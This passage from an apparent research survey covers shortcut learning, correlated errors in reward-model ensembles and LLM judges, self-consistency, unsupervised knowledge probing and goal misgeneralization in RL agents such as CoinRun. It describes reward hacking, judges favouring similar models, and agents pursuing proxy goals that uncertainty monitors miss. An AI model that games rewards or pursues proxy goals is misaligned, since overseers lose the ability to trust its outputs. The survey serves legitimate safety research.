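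landbird on land: 0.80 × 0.38/0.475 = 0.64

waterbird on land: 0.20 × 0.12/0.025 = 0.96.

After rescaling, the probability of a waterbird is 0.96/(0.64 + 0.96) = 60%, so the prediction changes from landbird to waterbird.

The assumption also resolves the earlier ambiguity in Colored MNIST. If shape still matches the label on 75% of images, and shape and colour agree on only 30%, then q, the share of images on which colour matches the label, is 0.1.

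Sun and colleagues use the estimated shares to adjust predictions, but a team could also use them to choose a model. If each group looks the same in source and target data, a model is equally accurate on that group in both. The team can therefore estimate the model's target accuracy by averaging its source accuracies on the groups, weighted by the groups' estimated target shares. Suppose the team estimates that 50% of the target data are conflict examples. The earlier background model, which is right on 98% of ordinary images and 40% of conflict examples, would have an estimated target accuracy of 69%. The bird model would have 92%, so the team would correctly choose the bird model.

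The group accuracies have to come from labelled source images that the models haven't trained on, and few of those images are conflict examples. With 56 conflict examples, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

Sun and colleagues ran experiments on a version of Colored MNIST and on chest X-rays, where the patient's sex was the shortcut. They varied the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the target data from one extreme to the other. Models trained the standard way did steadily worse as the target data moved away from the source data, while methods that ignored the shortcut did equally well at every correlation. The adjusted model matched those methods when the shortcut carried no information and did better in most other cases, because it can also use the shortcut as evidence when the correlation is reversed. The adjustment worked with as few as 64 unlabelled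 images and improved with 512.

The method needs training images annotated with the shortcut's value, so a team that doesn't suspect the background can't use it. Sun and colleagues report good preliminary results with up to 90% of the annotations missing. Like ATC, the method can fail when the images within a group change.

### Inferring the groups

When nobody has recorded the shortcut, a team can try to infer which source examples conflict with it. Several methods rely on a network learning the shortcut early in training. JTT treats the images that a partly trained network gets wrong as likely to conflict with the shortcut, while SPARE clusters the network's outputs from the first one or two passes through the data.

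In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the shortcut takes longer to learn. They built two versions of a dataset in which the task was to recognise a type of place and the shortcut was an object added to the picture. In the version with the faster-learned shortcut, the object for each class was always the same kind, such as a golf ball. In the slower version, it could be any of three kinds, such as a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball.

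| Worst-group accuracy | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL, another method that infers groups | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

With the slow shortcut, the network already used some core features early in training, so its early mistakes were less useful for identifying the groups. Kumar's blur test is instead run at the end of training to find conflict examples, but nobody has reported how well it works on a slow shortcut.

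These methods often still need some labels, though fewer than full annotation. Joshi and colleagues found that poor training settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, and they used validation images with group labels to choose the settings for every method.

A team that has to annotate some examples anyway can also use them to infer the shortcut in the rest. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the shortcut from a small annotated sample, adds the network's confident predictions to its training data, and then uses the inferred groups for Group DRO. Confidence rises fastest on the common groups, so the method sets a separate threshold for each group to balance the number of examples added. On CelebA, annotating 993 of 182,637 examples gave about the same worst-group accuracy as annotating all of them.

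Inferred groups can help a team choose a model even when they are quite inaccurate. Suppose a detector flags a set of labelled validation images and only 37% of them are conflict examples, the same share as in Kumar's flagged training images. The background model above would be right on about 77% of the flagged images and the bird model on 92%, so the team would still correctly choose the bird model.

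### Labelling the images on which candidates differ

The most direct test is to label some target images. Labelling an image doesn't help to choose between two models that make the same prediction on it, so a team that only wants to know which model is better can label just the images on which they differ.

On Colored MNIST with q = 0.1, the shape-only model is right on 75% of target images and the colour-only model on 10%. They differ on 70% of images. With two classes, exactly one of them is right on each of these disputed images, and it is the shape-only model in

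(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10) ≈ 96% of cases.

One label on a disputed image therefore identifies the better model with 96% probability, and three labels raise this to 99.6%. The table shows how many labels a team needs for a 95% chance of choosing correctly as the shift becomes milder, assuming it picks the model with more correct answers and breaks ties with a coin toss.

| q | Accuracy, shape-only and colour-only | Disputed images | Labels needed, disputed images only | Labels needed, random images |
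|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% and 10% | 70% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 75% and 50% | 50% | 9 | about 20 |
| 0.7 | 75% and 70% | 40% | about 170 | about 430 |

Choosing between two models takes many labels only when they are almost equally accurate, so a few are enough when the wrong choice would be disastrous. Labelling only the images on which the models disagree saves little at q = 0.1, because they disagree on most images anyway. It saves much more when disagreements are rare. If two models differ on 5% of images, a team that labels at random needs about 20 labels to get one that helps it choose.

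If the team labels a random sample of the disputed images, it can estimate the gap in overall accuracy between the models by multiplying the share of images that are disputed by the difference in accuracy on them. Here that is 0.70 × (0.964 − 0.036), or 65 points. These labels don't give either model's overall accuracy. The shape-only model, for example, is right on 96% of disputed images but only 75% of all images.

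Targeted labelling fails when every candidate relies on the same shortcut. The colour-only model and the model that combines both cues make identical predictions on Colored MNIST, so there are no disputed images to label. The two runs that each follow the background 95% of the time differ on some images, but each is right on only half of those. A team could label hundreds of these disputed images and conclude the two models are equally good, even though both are wrong on 86% of the target data.

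Labelling ten randomly chosen target images would reveal the problem. A run with an error of 86% would get five or more of them wrong more than 99% of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time for a run that was as accurate on the target as on the source. It makes sense to label a small random sample first to check that at least one candidate is acceptable, then spend the rest of the labelling budget on images on which the candidates disagree. If all the candidates fail the random check, the team needs a different pool of candidates, and forced disagreement is one way to create it.

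## Reward models and language models that agree on the same mistake

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers that researchers could train many times. Developers of large language models also rely on agreement. They may train a model on the average score of several judges, or ask it the same question repeatedly and keep the most common answer. Both practices work best if the judges or answers tend to be wrong in different ways.

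Large models often make the same errors. Averaging and voting can still improve accuracy, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if the errors were independent.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses by how much people would probably like them. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the reward model estimates the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ as

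σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Developers use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking occurs when a language model gets higher scores by exploiting such errors instead of giving better responses.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent this. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on data like the training data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked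 different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models picked better summaries than single reward models did. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one in 90% of cases when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds, in 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and in 85.3% on average for single reward models. The larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it might share their errors. A separate language model also favoured the ensembles, but its judgments revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's did.

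All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy.

Length fits the definition of a shortcut, because the preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer. Lists fit it less well, because they were about as common in rejected responses as in preferred ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves responses far from the training data, where all the reward models can be wrong in the same direction.

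Later results also depend on whether the judges share a bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several models to judge a language model's answers to school maths problems during training. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but in long training runs it kept rising while the answers became less accurate. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) had more success with models that fill in missing parts of images. One reward model favoured bright, complex and vivid images, while another had the opposite bias. An ensemble fell between the two and gave the best results.

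### What disagreement between judges measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why judges' disagreement can be a poor guide to the error of their average score. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all of them and uⱼ is independent for each judge. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

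expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement doesn't depend on c, the error that all the judges share. For example, two panels might each have five judges whose individual errors have a variance of 1. In the first panel, the shared error accounts for 0.1 of that variance, so disagreement is 0.72 and the average score has an error variance of 0.28. In the second, the shared error accounts for 0.9, so disagreement falls to 0.08 but the error variance of the average rises to 0.92. A team that preferred the panel with less disagreement would choose the one whose average is less accurate.

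Afrin and Shihab also proved that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption, as it does with the unlabelled images in Colored MNIST.

If the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, the panel is worth

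J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one audit, four reward models were worth only about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured errors relative to another learned judge. Independent noise in that judge would look like an error shared by all the others and make the panel seem less diverse than it is. If the reference judge had the same biases as the panel, the audit would miss them.

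In a separate test on school maths problems with known answers, a panel of five judges picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

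| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models agreed on their shared errors 6.6 points more often if they had the same developer and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often on HELM, compared with about 5 points on Hugging Face.

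Larger models also tend to make the same errors, but mostly because they are more accurate. After accounting for accuracy and other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in model size raised agreement by only about 0.1 points. Models of similar size agreed somewhat more than models of very different sizes.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

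Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their chosen answers.

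Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks in the study. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

They also asked nine models to judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. A team that chose between them by the judge's acceptance rate would probably have picked the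 less accurate model, though the two formats may not test exactly the same ability.

### What causes a shared mistake

Models can give the same wrong answer without relying on a shortcut. A question may have one wrong option that looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know the answer. Suppose two models independently choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%. They will agree on

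0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 60% of their shared errors,

which is the average that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to being right.

When models don't know the answer and no wrong option stands out, their answers should scatter. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would be expected to pick the most popular one. Across the questions, the actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. Not knowing the answer could explain the questions where the models' answers scattered, but something must have drawn the models to the same answer on the others.

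When models agree on an answer that doesn't match the answer key, the key may be wrong and the models right, as with most of the confident errors that Jones and colleagues inspected in MultiNLI. Or the models may share a shortcut and be wrong. Agreement looks the same in both cases, so someone has to check the key independently to tell them apart.

A researcher can test for a shortcut by changing the suspected cue while leaving the correct answer unchanged. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes such a test from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). Shuffling the answer options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement must have come from the position of the options rather than their content.

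*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It attributes this to shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option. This explanation is plausible, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the models misread a cue, lacked the same knowledge or were given a flawed question.

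### Answers that stay wrong when resampled

A single language model's answers can also agree with each other. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A technique called self-consistency samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Semantic entropy uses the same variation to detect errors, by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and calculating the entropy over the groups. It is high when the answers differ in meaning and low when they all mean the same thing.

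Semantic entropy can therefore detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but not systematic errors that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. In tests of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

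The table shows how well several methods detected the two kinds of error when Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions. Each figure is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
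| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's activations added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's poor result follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors, since all the samples for a self-consistent error have the same meaning. The other methods don't compare samples, so their drop is more informative. The two classifiers did best, but training them required labelled answers.

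A second model helped because the two models rarely made the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the much higher agreement rates from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. For example, if the second model got wrong a quarter of the questions that the first model got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 40% of that quarter, the overlap would be 10%.

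Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more alike. He used two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning switched on or off, so he could compare each model with itself. He sampled eight answers to each question and calculated the probability that two wrong answers picked at random were the same. For example, if five answers are wrong, and three are the same while the other two differ from them and from each other, this probability is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 30%.

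Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons (both models on five benchmarks). For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on open-ended maths problems and from 61% to 74% on hard science questions with four options. The result also held on just the problems where the model made repeated errors both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

The more accurate mode's errors were therefore more repetitive, but there were fewer of them. With reasoning on, the share of problems where most samples were wrong was 2.7 times smaller.

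Weighting the votes by confidence didn't reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. With reasoning off, the smaller Qwen3 model's answers were more likely to be right when it gave them a higher probability, but with reasoning on, they were more likely to be wrong.

### When voting helps

With enough samples, a majority vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, so voting helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time on two questions, where one wrong answer is more common, and 50% of the time on a third, where the right answer is the most common. A single sample is right 30% of the time on average. After many samples, the vote is wrong on the first two questions and right on the third, so its accuracy is 33%. Voting raises average accuracy in this example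 even though it lowers accuracy on two of the three questions.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this pattern on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised one small model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the problems. It raised a second small model's average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered its accuracy on 65.7% of them. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones.

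On the open-ended maths problems in Althoubi's study, most models answered the large majority of questions correctly, and voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. This was true with and without reasoning. Open-ended questions also have many possible wrong answers, so errors are less likely to coincide than on questions with four options.

Voting among different models can improve accuracy even when they share some errors, but shared errors make unanimous agreement less trustworthy. Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. Their errors could all be independent, or the models could all make the same mistake on 20% of questions and each be independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest.

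| | Independent errors | Same mistake on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one model | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.4% | 33% |

Voting is worthwhile in both cases, but a team that skipped human review whenever all five models agreed would accept few errors in the first case and many in the second.

Real models can also be wrong on a large share of the answers they repeat most consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found a positive but weak correlation between agreement and correctness, from 0.20 to 0.59. On hard science questions, 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong. Althoubi notes that this figure comes from students' separate runs, which didn't record the exact model version. The study still recommends agreement as a coarse signal that takes little compute, for example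 to decide which questions need more samples.

In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that voting doesn't help, but this comparison puts voting at a disadvantage because a team without labels wouldn't know which model was best. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, which the paper treats as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

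A team can check whether the models' errors are independent enough by labelling some questions and measuring how often unanimous answers are wrong. The questions need to resemble those the models will face in use, or the check can be misleading, as it was for the two runs that relied on the same background.

### Consistency as a guide to truth

Some methods use consistency to find out what a language model knows when people can't supply the correct answers. One of these, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's internal activations on both texts and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to give each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

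[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. A probe that perfectly tracks the truth would therefore have zero loss.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can also reach zero loss by tracking any other yes-or-no feature of the question. For example, it could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse otherwise. Both terms are then zero for every question, whatever the correct answers are. The theorem doesn't show which feature the probe will learn, which depends on which features are easiest to find, as with simplicity bias in classifiers.

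In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, probes trained without labels identified the sentiment well. The researchers then added a character called Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they inserted a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, either positive or negative, and then asked the model for its own.

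The probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment. Two simpler methods, one that looked for the main direction of variation in the activations and one that looked for two clusters, did the same. A plot of the activations showed that the review's sentiment was still present but less prominent than Alice's opinion. In another version, the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly.

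These prompts deliberately add a prominent feature, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary data. In the instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was as clear only when the opinion was more emphatic and repeated several times. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to correct the problem by grouping similar activations and removing the features that separate the groups. Contrast-consistent search already removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be the truth either.

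In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to tell correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones. When the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

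Another test used political statements that could be classified by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many directions in the activations, but ensembling didn't reliably solve the problem across tasks.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a related method, internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the language model can predict from each other. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method, without human labels, performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. For that task, the most coherent labels must have been close to what people wanted.

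But labels that followed Alice's opinion would also be easy to predict from each other and need not contradict one another. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation than internal coherence maximization, which they didn't test. In their method, a model labels examples and then uses those labels as a guide in the next round. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, only this method produced labels that matched explicitness clearly better than toxicity. On the political statements, however, its labels followed political leaning.

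Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people need these methods most when they have no correct labels to check against. Even without correct labels, a team can test for a particular distraction by inserting a random opinion into its prompts and measuring how often the resulting labels match that opinion. But this can't rule out a distracting feature that nobody thought to test.

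## What this means for detecting a misgeneralized goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal much as a classifier learns a shortcut. If two goals earned the same reward throughout training, the agent may have learned either one, and its behaviour in training won't show which. It may later pursue the wrong goal skilfully and without hesitation, so confidence and agreement are weak tests of an agent's goal too. But an agent acts over many steps, which gives evaluators more behaviour to examine than a single prediction does.

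### Goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, an agent gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues an unintended goal.

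One test for goal misgeneralization compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a policy without a goal. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns low reward and a goal explains its path better. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of a goal when an agent walked to where its target used to be, and 7% when an agent got stuck after starting from a new position. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

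*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between a loss of competence and a misgeneralized goal with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When its view was turned upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a loss of competence. With a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still avoided obstacles skilfully but followed the partner, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. It kept following while its rewards were negative, even though it could observe them.

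A badly specified reward is a different problem, in which an agent scores well on the reward developers wrote but doesn't do what they wanted. The sphere agent had a correct reward in training and scored badly on that same reward later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can occur together.

Making an agent more competent can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a model of how the world works. A better model reduces failures of competence, but it also makes an agent that has learned the wrong goal better at achieving that goal.

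### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

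The success rate alone can hide a misgeneralized goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it had partly learned the intended goal. The small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

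"Run to the end" could mean moving right or moving to the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent's prediction of its future reward was wrong in another way. The predicted reward was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. A team without access to the true rewards could not have used these predictions to detect the failure.

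Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but such a small share doesn't guarantee success. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of the total reward available in training, so training that nearly maximises average reward could still produce such an agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible under this kind of training, but not when training minimises the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. This objective, like Group DRO, focuses on the worst case. In grid-world experiments, existing methods based on it were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises this shortfall.

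### From shortcuts to goals

The classifier problem corresponds closely to the CoinRun experiment.

| Classifier | Agent | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Intended goal | Get the coin |
| Shortcut | Proxy goal | Move right |
| Source data | Training environments | Levels with the coin at the end |
| Conflict example | Situation where the two goals require different actions | The coin is in the middle of the level |
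| Missing labels | Missing rewards | Nobody records whether the agent got the coin |
| Confidence | Low entropy of the agent's action probabilities | The agent almost always chooses to move right |
| Agreement between training runs | Separately trained agents choose the same action | They all run past the coin |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a counterpart to the impossibility result for classifiers. It considers two goals that have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, but in some new situation, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first. Training on the first goal can then produce a capable agent that pursues the second. An agent that is good at the second goal everywhere also behaves perfectly in training, so the training results can't rule it out.

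The proof shows only that this can happen. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, agents needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for opening the chests. After training with few keys and many chests, the agents went out of their way to collect surplus keys.

### Whether confidence and agreement would reveal the wrong goal

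The argument that they would not has two premises:

1. A competent agent has low action entropy, even where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions.
2. Agents trained in the same way learn the same proxy goal.

If both are true, the agents will confidently choose the same wrong action. Suppose two agents each move right with a probability of 97% wherever the coin is. Each agent's action entropy is 0.19 bits, and the two choose the same action 94% of the time, whether the coin is ahead or behind. Entropy and agreement therefore can't distinguish the two cases, for the same reason as in the earlier argument about unchanged outputs.

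Action entropy, which is low when an agent is confident about what to do, was an unreliable sign of novelty in competent CoinRun agents. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained each agent on four levels and found that entropy fell as the agents improved. They then tested how well entropy distinguished familiar levels from new ones, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the eight agents that learned to collect the coin reliably, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 after the first training update, but from 0.52 to 0.76 at the end of training. The new levels had different layouts, which should be easier to detect than a moved coin.

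Competent agents can also have high action entropy. If two routes to the coin are equally short, an agent may choose between them with equal probability, which gives an entropy of one bit even if the agent is certain of the goal. Action entropy measures uncertainty about what to do next, so it can be high when an agent has the right goal and low when it has the wrong one.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the test. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several random seeds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests one reason for this. In a simple simulated policy, how a trait changed during training depended on its correlation with reward and on how common it was at the start. Training runs with similar starting policies and the same rewards will therefore tend to favour the same proxies.

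Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents that agree in one situation can disagree in another. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, so they seemed to have learned to follow colour. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

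The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Agents that detected the yellow line mainly through the green channel would follow a green line, while those that relied on the red channel would follow the gem. A team that tested only the red line would have seen the agents agree and missed this difference.

Rare goals are harder to find. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. A pool of 20 agents would have about a 4% chance of including one that rare.

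Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest training several models and consulting a person when the models disagree. This works only if some of the models learned the intended goal. If they all learned the same proxy, they won't disagree, so the person won't be consulted. Similarly, an ensemble of reward models can't correct an error that all its members share. Training the models to disagree, as has been done with classifiers, might produce one that learned the intended goal.

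### When the agent still responds to the intended goal

An agent that partly pursues the intended goal may become less certain where that goal conflicts with the misgeneralized one. Suppose the agent is at a fork and the end of the level is to the right. The end adds 3 to the log-odds that the agent goes right. The coin adds c if it is also on the right and subtracts c if it is on the left. The agent therefore goes right with probability σ(3 + c) in the first case and σ(3 − c) in the second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

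| Pull of the coin, c | Entropy, coin on the right | Entropy, coin on the left | Chance of going the wrong way, coin on the left | Chance that two such agents agree, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.13 bits | 0.53 bits | 88% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.06 bits | 0.84 bits | 73% | 61% |

When c is 1, the agent still goes the wrong way 88% of the time, but its entropy is four times as high as in training. A team could notice this by comparing similar forks. A monitor that flagged every decision above a fixed entropy would be less useful, because a harmless choice between two equal routes has higher entropy than any conflict in the table.

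An agent can pursue the intended goal in some situations and a proxy in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent from Langosco and colleagues that was trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point of decision, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

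They also found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The network had therefore retained information about the intended goal, even though the agent sometimes ignored the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not measure whether action entropy rose when the goals conflicted, so we don't know whether a simpler monitor would have detected the conflict.

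### Agents that can ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether an agent's uncertainty reveals the CoinRun failure. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the next action. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including action entropy and the probability of the most likely action.

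All five measures helped the agent get the coin more often than it did alone, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent usually became uncertain enough to ask for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely did so when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

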